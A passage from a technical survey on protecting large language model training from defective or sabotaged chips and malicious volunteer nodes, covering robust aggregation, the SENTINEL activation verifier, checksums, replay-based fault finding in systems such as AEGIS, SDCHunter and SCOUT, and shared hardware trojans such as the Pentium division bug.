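| MegaScale 175B | Tensor 8, pipeline 8 | 64 | 192 | 1.08% | 96 of 12,288 | 94 |
| Skywork-MoE | Expert 4, pipeline 12 | 48 | 32 | 1.43% | 16 of 1,536 | 14 |
| GLM-130B | Tensor 4, pipeline 8 | 32 | 24 | 2.14% | 12 of 768 | 10 |

Megatron 1T, a trillion-parameter model, is the most vulnerable because it has only six replicas, each spread over 512 chips. If one chip in a thousand is defective, the rate that Mitra and colleagues estimated from Google's fleet, about 40% of these replicas would contain a defective chip. The chance that at least two of the six would is 77%, and Krum cannot tolerate two corrupted replicas out of six. At the same defect rate, only about 15 of the 128 replicas in the Llama 3 layout would contain a defective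 chip.

These figures assume that every defective chip makes errors at the same step, which should rarely happen with random defects. The worst-placement column is more relevant to sabotage, since an attacker could make the chips fail together.

### How expert parallelism mixes the replicas

Expert parallelism can let one bad chip corrupt more than one gradient. In a common arrangement, each chip in a group processes its own share of the batch and has its own copy of the attention layers, but holds only some of the experts. It therefore depends on results from other chips in the group at every expert layer.

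Avraham and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 uses no tensor parallelism and relies on pipeline parallelism and 64-way expert parallelism. Suppose each layer in such a group has 256 experts, four per chip, and the router sends each token to eight experts at random. A single faulty chip then handles about 12% of the tokens from every chip in the group. After four expert layers, about 40% of all tokens have passed through it, and attention spreads its errors to other tokens in the same texts.

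If a chip hosting an expert is faulty, all 64 chips that send it tokens can end up with bad gradients for their attention layers. A robust rule that compares the 64 gradients may find no outlier, because the fault affects them all similarly. Taking the median of the experts' outputs for each token would not work either, since experts are different networks and should give different outputs.

DeepSeek-V3 limits how many servers each token can be sent to. This reduces traffic, but a faulty server can still receive tokens from every chip in the group.

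Errors can also spread in the other direction, from a chip with a faulty attention layer to experts throughout the group that receive its tokens. Each expert's gradient sums the effects of tokens from all 64 chips, so it already includes the bad contribution before a robust rule can compare gradients.

For this reason, an operator should count complete sets of experts as workers, even if the cluster divides its batch into many more shares. Consider a cluster of 2,048 chips with 16 pipeline stages and 64-way expert parallelism. Each stage has 128 chips, each producing its own attention gradient, but only two complete sets of experts. One bad chip can contaminate 64 of the 128 attention gradients, which leaves no honest majority. For each expert, the rule has only two gradients to compare, too few to identify the wrong one.

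Smaller expert groups reduce the share of attention gradients that one bad chip can contaminate. The A.X K2 cluster has room for eight complete sets of experts, so one bad chip would contaminate an eighth of these gradients. With the 12 replicas listed for MegaScale-MoE, it would contaminate a twelfth.

### Repeating the work of a pipeline stage

When a pipeline has several replicas, several chips run the same stage on different data, which makes two kinds of defence possible. One gives two chips the same data and compares their outputs. The other checks whether each chip's activations look statistically normal.

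Lu and colleagues proposed the first approach in a 2024 position paper. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using half the machines for training and the other half to repeat their work as a check. With 320 machines, only 160 would advance the training.

Dolatabadi and colleagues say this method catches every attacker but processes 6,483 tokens per second, compared with 12,966 for their own method. They call the comparison conceptual, and the first figure is exactly half the second, so it appears to have been calculated rather than measured. Like the duplicated slices in IOTA, the method fails if both machines return the same wrong answer.

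### How SENTINEL checks activations

SENTINEL avoids the repeated work by comparing each machine's output with a running average. It was designed for training over the internet on volunteers' hardware. Each machine holds one stage of the model, and several machines hold copies of the same stage.

Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages, and all activations and gradients pass through them. The gradients here are the ones that one stage sends back to the stage before it, rather than the weight gradients that a robust rule combines. The method works as follows:

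1. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations from all the nodes. In the main experiments, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the mean of the current activations. A second running average covers the gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.
2. When a node sends a new vector, the verifier measures its distance from the previous running average in four ways: the mean absolute difference, the Euclidean distance after rescaling both vectors, the share of entries with opposite signs, and a comparison of the two distributions of values.
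3. It compares each distance with recent normal distances for that stage. If d is the new distance, q₂ the recent median, and q₁ and q₃ the 25th and 75th percentiles, the verifier flags the node when

|d − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

4. It adjusts k to keep false alarms close to a target rate.
5. When it flags a node's activations, the later verifiers know that the data is tainted and do not blame the nodes that process it next. In the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with their running average.
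6. A node's fifth violation leads to a ban, and a long run of clean steps cancels a violation. A deviation 100 times the limit leads to an immediate ban.

Suppose the recent distances have a median of 1.0, with percentiles of 0.9 and 1.1, and k is 1.5. The verifier then flags any distance of 0.7 or less, or 1.3 or more. The lower limit matters because a node could skip the computation and send a vector very close to the running average. Such a vector is suspicious because real activations vary from batch to batch.

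If more than half the nodes in a stage look abnormal at once, the verifier treats this as a change in training and clears the flags. This prevents mass bans when activations shift naturally, but it also means SENTINEL would miss a sudden fault shared by most of the nodes.

### What SENTINEL assumes

The verifiers must be honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues also assume that honest nodes run the first and last stages, because those nodes handle the training text and compute the loss. In the experiments, honest nodes ran the first layer and the last two. Training starts with a warm-up period, usually 1,000 steps, in which every node is honest, so that the verifiers can learn what normal values look like.

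Fewer than half the nodes in each stage can be malicious, which is a stricter condition than an honest majority overall. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment meets it with probability at least 1 − ε if

b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

where b is the number of malicious nodes, p the number of stages and d the number of nodes per stage. With 16 stages of 128 nodes and ε = 5%, the formula allows 716 malicious nodes out of 2,048.

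With eight nodes per stage, as in the main experiments, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A direct binomial calculation gives a limit of about 11 malicious nodes out of 128, or 9%. Most of the experiments fixed the share of attackers in every stage at 25% or 37.5%, which avoided this problem.

A second theorem limits the damage from attackers who stay below the detection threshold. For a fixed threshold τ and a malicious share γ, the error they can cause in a stage's weight gradient is at most

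G · γτ / (L(1 + γ))

where L limits how quickly the distance measure can change as a vector changes, and G limits how much the network can amplify an error.

G can be large because it is the product of the possible amplification in every later stage. If ten later stages could each enlarge an error by a factor of 1.5, the combined factor would be about 58. The proof also assumes SGD with momentum and a fixed threshold, but the experiments used AdamW and thresholds that changed during training.

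SENTINEL does not protect the averaging of weight gradients across replicas, so an operator would also need a robust rule for that step. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with Krum and Bulyan and found that training still worked, with final losses of 3.87 and 3.88. The attackers in that test tampered only with the traffic between stages, so the result shows that the methods are compatible but does not measure their combined protection.

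### What SENTINEL caught and missed

The main experiments trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps on 128 simulated nodes, split into 16 stages of eight nodes each. The simulations ran on one to three servers with eight GPUs each. Two nodes in each attacked stage were malicious, and a quarter of the attackers were active at a time.

Without an attack, the final validation loss was 3.82. The table shows a selection of the results.

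| Attack | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Activations replaced with zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Activations replaced with subtle noise | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Activations reversed in sign | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients replaced with subtle noise | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
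| Gradients reversed in sign | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped at random | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

The two rows on subtle noise refer to the strongest of three versions, which is based on the attack by Baruch and colleagues.

A loss of 11.76 means the model had learned nothing useful, since giving equal probability to each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would produce the same loss. SENTINEL prevented almost all the damage from activation attacks and usually banned the attackers within about six or seven steps.

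Comparing gradients with their running average failed to detect attackers who reversed their gradients. A likely reason is that gradient values vary around zero between batches, so their average is also close to zero and a reversed gradient is about as far from it as the original. Activations tend to keep a more consistent pattern, so reversing them is easier to detect.

Flipping 1% of the gradient signs escaped detection and raised the loss by 0.17, which corresponds to about 19% higher perplexity. That would be a serious loss of quality in a large training run. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection have little effect on training, but this is true of only some of them.

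The verifiers needed the running average to avoid accusing honest nodes. In one test with old activations, verifiers that compared each node with the current average instead still flagged every attacker, but 77% of the nodes they flagged were honest, and the final loss was 6.25. With the running average, they made no false accusations and the loss was 3.83. Using several distance measures also mattered. Against a mixture of attacks, rescaled Euclidean distance alone left a loss of 10.27, compared with 3.83 for all four measures.

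In tests, SENTINEL also caught all the attackers who knew the method, kept their own running averages and added a steady drift in a chosen direction. But this attack was strong enough to raise the unprotected loss to 7.78, so the result is less informative about an attacker who tunes the drift to stay just below the threshold.

The method remained effective when up to 60% of the attackers coordinated, but above that it flagged many more honest nodes as attackers.

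### Larger models and separate machines

SENTINEL performed less consistently in larger tests. With 256 nodes, it caught only 26% of the attackers who added random noise to their activations. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 64 nodes, it caught no attackers of this type, although the loss rose only from 3.72 to 3.74.

Against old activations in the same model, it caught every attacker, but only 37.5% of the nodes it flagged were malicious. Three of every eight nodes in the attacked stages were malicious, so flagging every node in those stages would have given the same result. Dolatabadi and colleagues did little tuning for these larger tests, and better thresholds might improve the results.

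The largest model had about 4 billion parameters and was trained on 176 nodes. Under mixed activation attacks, SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and 95% of the nodes it flagged were malicious. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. The run lasted only 5,000 steps and used small batches of 96 texts.

SENTINEL also worked on two small mixture-of-experts models. But each node held a whole layer with all its experts, so these tests do not show how it would handle tokens sent between chips.

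One SENTINEL experiment used 128 separate cloud machines and 32 verifiers. It followed the design of SWARM, an internet training system in which each piece of work goes to any available node in the next stage. Under mixed attacks on activations and gradients, SENTINEL caught 67% of the attackers without banning any honest nodes, and training continued normally for 2,500 steps.

SWARM's flexible routing creates a problem similar to the one with expert parallelism. A bad node can send its output to any node in the next stage, and its errors can reach the running averages of all the verifiers. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that the verifiers could then mistake honest nodes for attackers.

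None of the tested attacks resembled a chip defect that corrupts a single number. In the main experiments, each node sent about 12.6 million activations per step. An error of 1,000 in one of them would change the mean absolute difference by less than 0.0001. SENTINEL might detect the error later if it spread through the network, but by then the verifier could flag the wrong stage.

Using SENTINEL in a data centre would also require trusted hardware between pipeline stages. Avraham and colleagues calculate that activations for a 4,096-token text take about 671 megabits in a model with 5,120 values per token. An extra transfer at 400 gigabits per second would take about 1.7 milliseconds, which might overlap with other work. The verifier would still have to process about 21 million values for each text at every stage boundary. If the operator ran the checks on the receiving accelerator to save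 time, the result would depend on a chip that might be faulty.

### Admission and monitoring in a public run

Pluralis Research, the group behind SENTINEL, also ran a much larger public training project. In 2026, Avraham and colleagues used their Agora system to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 outside nodes, most of them with consumer GPUs.

The model had seven pipeline stages, and only the operator's machines ran the first and last, which were the most sensitive. Volunteers could join the five middle stages, where about 12 volunteer nodes worked alongside four operator nodes. The operator's machines trained alone for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps.

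A central service called the Authorizer decided who could join. It checked that each node:

- had enough memory and a fast enough connection
- ran an unmodified copy of the software
- could communicate with the other nodes
- had an identity that the operator could later ban

It also chose the node's pipeline stage, mainly to balance the workload. Attackers therefore could not simply choose to gather in one stage and form a majority.

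Each admitted node received a signed credential, which other nodes could check without contacting the Authorizer. Credentials expired after a short time, so the operator could remove a node by refusing to renew its credential.

The operator capped participation at about 60 volunteers at a time. The Authorizer received 3.3 million join requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted nodes from 208 of them. It made 89% of its rejections because the run was full, and fewer than 0.5% for reasons such as modified software, an invalid access token or a blocked connection, so we can infer little from the rejection figures about how many people tried to attack the run.

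New nodes usually started with an out-of-date copy of their stage. For 400 steps, they received updated weights but did no training. For the next 100, they processed real data, but their weights still did not count towards the average. This 500-step wait was meant to protect training from outdated weights. It also delayed any attack through averaging, though a malicious node could have sent bad activations or gradients to other stages during the last 100 steps.

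Monitoring software tracked each node's GPU use, gradient size and success in exchanging weights. It compared the nodes in the network with the admission records and accepted training reports only from authorised machines. The node software also shut itself down after detecting invalid gradient values, a GPU failure, or two failed exchanges out of three. These shutdowns help with accidental faults, but an attacker who altered the software could disable them.

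Only the operator's machines averaged the weights, so a volunteer could not falsify the result directly. But the machines used an ordinary average weighted by the number of samples each node had processed, and each node kept its own count. A modified node might be able to submit bad weights and exaggerate its count to give them more influence.

Replacing that average with a robust rule would help more against bad weights than against bad activations. Agora sends each text to an available node at each stage and gives faster nodes more work, so it has no fixed replicas. Suppose one of 16 equally fast nodes in a middle stage is bad. With 2,048 texts per step, a node in another 16-node stage handles about 128, and about eight of those also pass through the bad node. The chance that none do is about 1 in 4,000, so almost every node would receive some corrupted data at each step, and comparing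 nodes within a stage would reveal no clear outlier.

The finished model had a training loss of 2.41. A centralised comparison run lasted 27,000 steps, and over those steps the model's loss stayed slightly higher. Volunteers joined 669 times and left 607 times, so the project is good evidence that a pipeline can tolerate unreliable machines, but much weaker evidence about deliberate attacks.

Someone who controls a computer can often fake the software check unless secure hardware confirms what the computer is running. A defective GPU running the genuine software would also pass the check. If that GPU returned plausible but wrong activations and finished its work on time, the admission checks and shutdown rules would give no reason to remove it.

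## Checksums, repeated computation and replay

Robust rules and statistical checks look for unusual results, so they can miss a wrong result that looks normal. Other methods check whether the result is correct, either by testing a mathematical property that the right answer must have or by repeating the calculation and comparing the answers bit by bit.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of the work in training a language model is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes far less computation than producing it. In *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (1984), Huang and Abraham did this with checksums. The software adds a row of column sums to the first matrix and a column of row sums to the second. Multiplying the enlarged matrices gives the ordinary product, plus the totals that its rows and columns should have:

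```
[1  2]   [5  6 | 11]   [19  22 |  41]
[3  4] × [7  8 | 15] = [43  50 |  93]
[4  6]                 [62  72 | 134]
```

The ordinary product is in the top-left corner, and its first row adds up to its checksum, 19 + 22 = 41. Suppose a faulty chip returns 25 instead of 22. The first row then adds up to 44 and the second column to 75, each 3 more than its checksum. The error must be where that row and column cross, and subtracting 3 corrects it.

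The row check calculates the same totals in two ways:

(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about 2N³ operations, while this check takes about 4N². For N = 4,096, the check adds about 0.05% more arithmetic. The real overhead is higher, because the chip also spends time moving data for the check.

Checksums miss errors that cancel out. If one row contains errors of +3 and −3, and the row below contains −3 and +3 in the same columns, every row and column total is still correct. Random defects are unlikely to produce this pattern, but an attacker who knows the check could.

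A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 replaces the column of ones with a random column r of zeros and ones. If the chip returns C as the product AB, the checker compares Cr with A(Br). When C contains an error, the two differ with probability at least one half. This is because, if the other entries of r stay fixed, switching the entry that multiplies a wrong value from 0 to 1 changes the difference between Cr and A(Br) in that value's row. At most one of the two choices can therefore make that difference zero.

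Each test takes about 6N² operations. After 20 tests with independent random columns, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million. For N = 4,096, the 20 tests take about 1.5% as many operations as the multiplication. The chip must not have access to r before it returns C, because errors computed from r could cancel out in the test.

### Allowing for rounding

Both checks assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results. Rounding to the 16-bit BF16 format can change a number by up to 0.4%. In a row of 4,096 values close to 1, the rounding errors typically add up to about 0.1. A check on such a row has to tolerate differences at least that large to avoid constant false alarms, so it misses smaller hardware errors.

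*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lowers this tolerance by calculating the checksum before results are rounded to BF16. A GPU's matrix units multiply BF16 numbers but add up the products in 32-bit form, and they round to BF16 only at the end. In tests with injected errors, the errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums computed from the rounded results to reach a similar detection rate.

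Another option is to look only for very large errors. *ATTNChecker* (2024) uses checksums to protect the attention calculation against infinities, NaNs and near-infinite numbers. Its experiments injected such faults while fine-tuning four language models, including BERT and GPT-2, on a server with four GPUs.

### Protecting the most vulnerable calculations

Xia and colleagues designed a set of protections, TrainSDC, around their finding that faults in attention's queries and keys do lasting damage with few visible signs. It has three parts:

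1. Each GPU computes the queries and keys twice and compares 128-bit fingerprints of the results.
2. For the rest of the forward pass, the software measures how much selected attention and feed-forward blocks change the size of the activations. It compares each replica's figure with the median of the others.
3. Before the backward pass, the software multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, or 32,768, which enlarges every gradient by the same factor. It divides the gradients by that factor before the update.

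If either of the first two checks raises an alarm, the GPUs discard the step's gradients and repeat the step.

The third part makes bit flips less harmful. In the earlier example, a flip in exponent bit 4 multiplied a gradient value of about one millionth by 65,536. After scaling, the value is about 0.03 and the same bit is 1, so the flip shrinks the value. Scaling does not help when the highest exponent bit flips, because that bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2.

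Xia and colleagues tested TrainSDC on models with 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, using six GPUs. They injected 813 faults over 814 training steps, each corrupting either 10 or 100,000 values. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than in a run without faults.

| Model | Protection | Overhead | 10 wrong values | 100,000 wrong values |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0% | 0.017 | Training failed |
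| Llama 3.2 1B | ATTNChecker | 7.65% | 0.018 | 0.107 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TrainSDC | 1.65% | Under 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0% | 0.023 | Training failed |
| Qwen3 0.6B | ATTNChecker | 36.7% | 0.021 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | TrainSDC | 6.76% | Under 0.001 | 0.001 |

The comparison puts ATTNChecker at a disadvantage, because many of the faults were outside attention or too small for it to target. The overhead figures come from steps without faults, so they exclude the time spent repeating steps after an alarm.

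TrainSDC's second check was the least reliable. It caught 35% of the smaller faults in the Llama model and 15% in the Qwen model, although it raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. The tests also switched off fault injection during repeated steps, but a permanently defective GPU might make another error then.

### Giving several workers the same data

Recomputing a whole gradient on other machines checks every operation used to produce it. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and gives every worker in a group the same data. The server takes the majority gradient from each group and adds these together. Even if all f Byzantine workers are in one group, the f + 1 honest workers there outvote them.

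With 15 workers and f = 2, there are three groups of five. Each worker processes a third of the batch instead of a fifteenth, which is five times as much work. Chen and colleagues proved that no scheme can always recover the exact gradient with fewer than 2f + 1 copies. With only 2f copies, the honest workers in a group might not be a majority.

In return, the finished model is identical to one trained without any Byzantine workers. Attackers can't pass off corrupted gradients as normal gradient noise, and convergence proofs for ordinary training apply unchanged.

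Chen and colleagues found that DRACO was anywhere from several times to orders of magnitude faster than rules based on the geometric median, on image networks up to ResNet-152. But those rules ran on a single server, where computing the median can take longer than computing the gradients. DRACO would probably be slower on a large cluster that shares the aggregation among its chips. A robust rule would add very little computation there, whereas DRACO would triple it to tolerate one bad worker. Tolerating 13 bad replicas out of 128 would require computing every gradient 27 times.

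ByzShield, by Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, uses fewer copies but allows some votes to be wrong. In one arrangement, a batch is split into 25 pieces, and each piece goes to three of 15 workers. No two workers have more than one piece in common, so two Byzantine workers can win the vote on at most one piece, or 4% of the batch. If the workers were in fixed groups of three, two attackers in the same group would control the vote on 20% of the batch.

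The server then takes the coordinate-wise median of the 25 winning results, which limits the effect of the bad one. This requires three times the normal computation, rather than five times as in DRACO, but the result is no longer exact.

### Reusing work that training already repeats

Duplication adds less work when training already does some of the computation twice. Many large runs save memory with activation checkpointing, in which each GPU discards most of its activations after the forward pass and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions, which checks much of the forward pass with little overhead. For the remaining operations, the GPU does the second calculation while it waits for data from other chips, or immediately if it lacks the memory to postpone it.

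Park and colleagues tested the method on up to 32 GPUs with three large models, including Llama 3 70B. They measured an overhead of 3–14% compared with unprotected training, and throughput 12–35% higher than with plain duplication. These figures imply that plain duplication reduced throughput by at most slightly more than a third, rather than by half, probably because communication time did not double.

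SpareTrain runs both calculations on the same GPU, so it misses a defect that gives the same wrong answer twice. Evidence suggests that many defects are less consistent. Lei and colleagues ran a small training job 50 times on one defective GPU, and only one run went wrong. But some of ByteDance's defective GPUs failed on every repetition, and if their wrong answers were also identical, a second run on the same GPU would not reveal the defect.

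### Replaying a job to find the faulty machine

ByteRobust, which manages ByteDance's training clusters, prioritizes restarting a job quickly (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). When the cause of a failure is unclear, it removes a whole group of suspect machines instead of searching for the exact fault. During a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, productive training took up as much as 97% of the total time.

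Lei and colleagues describe how ByteRobust finds silent errors by dividing the cluster into groups in two different ways and replaying a deterministic job on each group. Suppose 36 machines form a six-by-six grid. Each row runs the job as a separate group, and then each column does. If the second row and the fifth column return wrong results, the faulty machine is the one they share. If two machines in different rows and columns are faulty, two rows and two columns return wrong results, which leaves four machines that could be at fault.

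Replay finds nothing if the defect does not reappear. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much computation it takes to diagnose one defective GPU by this kind of replay:

| Share of replays in which the defect visibly changes the loss | Computation needed, compared with one full training run |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.029% |
| 10% | 0.29% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 290% |

Waiting for a visible change in the loss is therefore impractical for rare defects. SDCHunter, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, compares intermediate results instead. It starts when engineers notice a symptom such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash:

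1. The system divides the job's replicas into two halves, which both start from the latest checkpoint and process the same data.
2. It hashes the values that pass between pipeline stages. On healthy hardware, the hashes from the two halves match exactly.
3. If they differ and there is no majority, another copy on spare machines shows which side is wrong.
4. The operator removes the suspicious machines, and training resumes within an hour of the alarm.
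5. The suspicious group then repeats the faulty step offline beside a healthy group, this time with hashes inside every layer. The first mismatch leads to the defective GPU, usually within another hour.

Hashing at the pipeline boundaries slowed the replay by less than 4%. Hashing after every operation would have made it almost eight times slower and could have hidden the defect. The error rates of two defective GPUs fell when they were monitored very closely, possibly because the monitoring changed the timing of the calculations.

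SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs in production. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected every defective GPU in their real-world comparison. However, the comparison may have used the same 40 GPUs, since the competing tests' percentages fit a sample of that size, and a perfect score would then be unsurprising. Its 91% detection rate for injected faults is more informative. In those tests, it detected errors after three steps on average.

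### The cost of determinism

Comparing hashes requires healthy machines to produce exactly the same bits, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Zheng and colleagues found that a change in the network alone could alter the loss, because the communication software then added numbers in a different order. Running a job on fewer GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

ByteDance fixed the order of operations inside each calculation and in every all-reduce, and rewrote some of the software that routes tokens to experts. It keeps these settings on during normal training so that a replay follows the original run exactly. The settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, and debugging took 70% less time. The main drawback of determinism for ByteDance seems to have been the engineering work it required.

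### Checking during normal training

SDCHunter examines a job only after something has visibly gone wrong. AEGIS, which Lei and colleagues built at ByteDance, runs two main kinds of check on calculations during training.

The first kind uses checksums. AEGIS checks ordinary matrix products with the 32-bit method described above, and it has a cheaper test for attention. For each token, the attention weights add up to 1. In the backward pass, attention receives a gradient for its outputs and uses the weights to share it out among the tokens' value vectors, so the total must stay the same. Suppose two tokens use weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and the output gradients are 2 and 5. The value gradients are

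0.7 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.4

0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.6

and both pairs add up to 7. This test has a gap where Xia and colleagues found the most lasting damage. If a query is already wrong when attention receives it, the weights are wrong but still add up to 1. Other checks have to catch that error.

The second kind of check compares fingerprints of the activations that training computes twice, and treats a mismatch as proof of an error. A checksum difference is only a reason for suspicion, so AEGIS saves the relevant inputs, repeats the calculation while the GPU is idle, and reports an error if the two results differ in any bit. If the same GPU repeats the calculation, the check would miss a defect that always gives the same wrong answer.

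During 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, with an overhead of 0.86%. Fingerprints caught 12 of the incidents, and checksums and related warnings caught the other six. Only three of the 18 had caused an obvious failure such as a NaN. Engineers probably would not have noticed the other 15, so the counts of SDC from other companies' training runs may be far too low. At the rate AEGIS found, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have an incident about every five days.

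AEGIS keeps its overhead low by running checksums on only some of the matrix products. Checking all of them slowed training by 2.35% on average. Other tests found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other faulty GPUs they have not found.

In a separate test, the researchers ran training ten times on each of eight machines that had previously made silent errors. AEGIS detected all eight machines, but none of its checks detected all eight on its own. The vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, found two. All eight machines had passed such tests before entering the training cluster, so the low detection rate partly reflects how the researchers obtained the machines.

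### A majority vote on identical inputs

SCOUT, the system that Wang proposes, compares chips that hold the same part of the model in different replicas. For a short test between training steps, it gives them all the same input:

1. One replica sends the input to a selected layer, along with the settings of its random-number generators, to its counterparts.
2. Every chip in the group runs the layer forwards and backwards on a copy of that input, without affecting training.
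3. The chips exchange 64-bit fingerprints of their results.
4. If more than half of the fingerprints match, SCOUT names the chips whose fingerprints differ.

Only the test has to be deterministic, not the whole training run. Comparing three chips is enough to identify one faulty chip, but comparing two shows only whether they disagree. SCOUT therefore could not identify the faulty chip in the mixture-of-experts example, where two complete sets of experts would leave only two chips to compare. In Megatron 1T's layout with six replicas, a vote can identify two faulty chips with the same role, whereas Krum tolerates only one bad replica.

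Many defects appear only for certain input values, so SCOUT can also repeat the test with the input multiplied by 0.1 and by 10. Wang estimates that in a model with 50 layers, testing one layer with all three inputs every 20 steps would add 3/(20 × 50), or 0.3%, to the computation. The estimate covers only the replay, and Wang has not measured the effect on the speed of a large run.

In one set of tests on 16 GPUs, SCOUT identified the right GPU for all 344 injected numerical errors, including 64 that were almost too small to see. It raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs. The injected errors came from software faults that stayed active during the test, which made them easier to catch than a rare hardware defect. If SCOUT repeats 0.3% of the work, a defect that strikes at random will cause about 330 errors in training for every one that appears in a test. A defect that corrupts one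 step in a thousand could go unnoticed for more than 300,000 steps.

By then, the saved checkpoints may contain the damage too. To limit this risk, SCOUT records which checkpoints have passed its tests, and the job restarts from the latest of these after a confirmed error. For mixture-of-experts models, a checkpoint qualifies only after two complete rounds of clean tests, because the number of tokens sent to each expert varies and different token counts can trigger different faults.

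### Settling a dispute with one small calculation

A majority vote fails if most of the participants return the same wrong answer. *Verde* (2025) describes a method that needs only one honest participant, as long as a trusted referee can repeat a very small part of the work. Several trainers run the same job, and if their results differ, the dispute proceeds as follows:

1. The trainers give the referee hashes of their saved checkpoints. The referee uses them to find the first training step at which the trainers disagree. By repeatedly halving the range, it could find one step among 100,000 with 17 comparisons.
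2. Within that step, the referee finds the first operation for which the trainers agree on the inputs but not on the output.
3. The referee performs that one operation and rejects any trainer whose answer is wrong.

The trainers must use a software library, RepOps, that makes their calculations deterministic. Otherwise, honest trainers could disagree because of rounding.

The usual limit of one half on the Byzantine fraction does not apply, because the referee supplies evidence that does not come from the workers. The method requires at least two complete training runs and at least one trainer free of the faults that affect the others. *Verde* warns that trainers who rent machines in the same data centre might not be independent.

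### How exact checks compare with robust aggregation

Exact comparison of two runs of the same calculation on the same input is far more sensitive than comparing gradients between replicas. Gradient noise between replicas can hide a 5% hardware error, but repeated runs have no such noise, so even one wrong bit is detectable.

Exact checks also work inside a replica. A checksum can test one chip's share of a layer under tensor parallelism, or a single expert's output, where there are no comparable outputs from which to take a median. Once operators know which chip failed, they can replace it and keep the rest of the replica. A robust aggregation rule would have to reject the whole replica's gradient each time the defect reappeared.

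The main advantage of a robust rule is that it applies to every gradient before the model changes. AEGIS and SCOUT miss a large error in a calculation they do not sample, and the operator may later have to restore an older checkpoint. A median or trimmed mean would limit the effect of that error in the same step. Robust rules also do not need bitwise determinism, so they can combine gradients from different kinds of hardware.

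The production systems look for accidental defects, so a deliberate attacker could evade them. Wang notes that SCOUT's vote does not guarantee agreement when participants behave arbitrarily. Someone who controls a server could compute correctly during each test and corrupt the gradient at other times, or send the expected fingerprint without using the correct result. A robust rule still limits that server's influence on the update, because it compares the gradients that the replicas submit. To catch the server as well, another machine would have to repeat steps of the server's real training work, chosen at random after the server had committed to its answers, as the validators of Gorbunov and colleagues do.

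## When every chip from one fab carries the same trojan

Robust aggregation can detect only errors that most workers do not share. If a fab has put the same trojan in every chip in a cluster, all n replicas can be Byzantine at once (f = n).

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose seven replicas should report slopes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 for one parameter, and a shared trojan subtracts 2 from each. The server receives values from −1.2 to −0.6. None of them stands out, and the median is −0.9 instead of 1.1. The same thing happens with any common error c:

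F(V₁ + c, …, Vₙ + c) = F(V₁, …, Vₙ) + c

This equation holds for the plain average, the trimmed mean, both medians, Krum and Bulyan. Adding the same vector to every gradient changes neither the order of the values in each coordinate nor the distances between gradients, so these rules pass on the shared error in full.

Centred clipping does slightly better because it limits how far each gradient can move the result from the previous one. If the previous result was 1.1 and the clipping radius is 0.5, the new result is 0.6 instead of −0.9. If the error persists, the next two results are 0.1 and −0.4, so the update has the wrong sign by the third step.

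Exact comparison fails as well, because chips with the same trojan return the same wrong bits. A majority vote could even identify the wrong chip as faulty. If 127 of 128 chips carried the trojan and one came from a clean batch, SCOUT would flag the clean chip.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's early Pentium processors all had the same flaw, which became public in 1994, though it came from a design mistake rather than sabotage. The processors used a table of 2,048 entries for division. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which examines the chip under a microscope, finds that 16 entries were missing, five of which caused wrong answers. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

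Nicely (2011), the mathematician who brought the Pentium's division flaw to public attention, recounts its discovery in *Pentium FDIV flaw*. He was adding up the reciprocals of prime numbers on several computers. In October 1994 his Pentium's total differed from that of an older Intel 486 by far more than rounding could explain, and he traced the difference to a single pair of primes. A second Pentium, with a motherboard from another manufacturer, and a third on display in a shop made the same error, while the 486s gave the right answer.

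The Pentiums agreed with one another to the last digit. Smith (1994), in *How Dr. Nicely's Pentium FDIV bug report reached the Internet*, reproduces a test of the reciprocal of 824,633,702,441:

| Processor | Result (× 10⁻¹²) |
|---|---:|
| Pentium, 60 MHz and 90 MHz | 1.21265962489116 |
| 486DX | 1.21265962940867 |

A vote among any number of flawed Pentiums would have confirmed the wrong value. Three Pentiums would also have outvoted two 486s.

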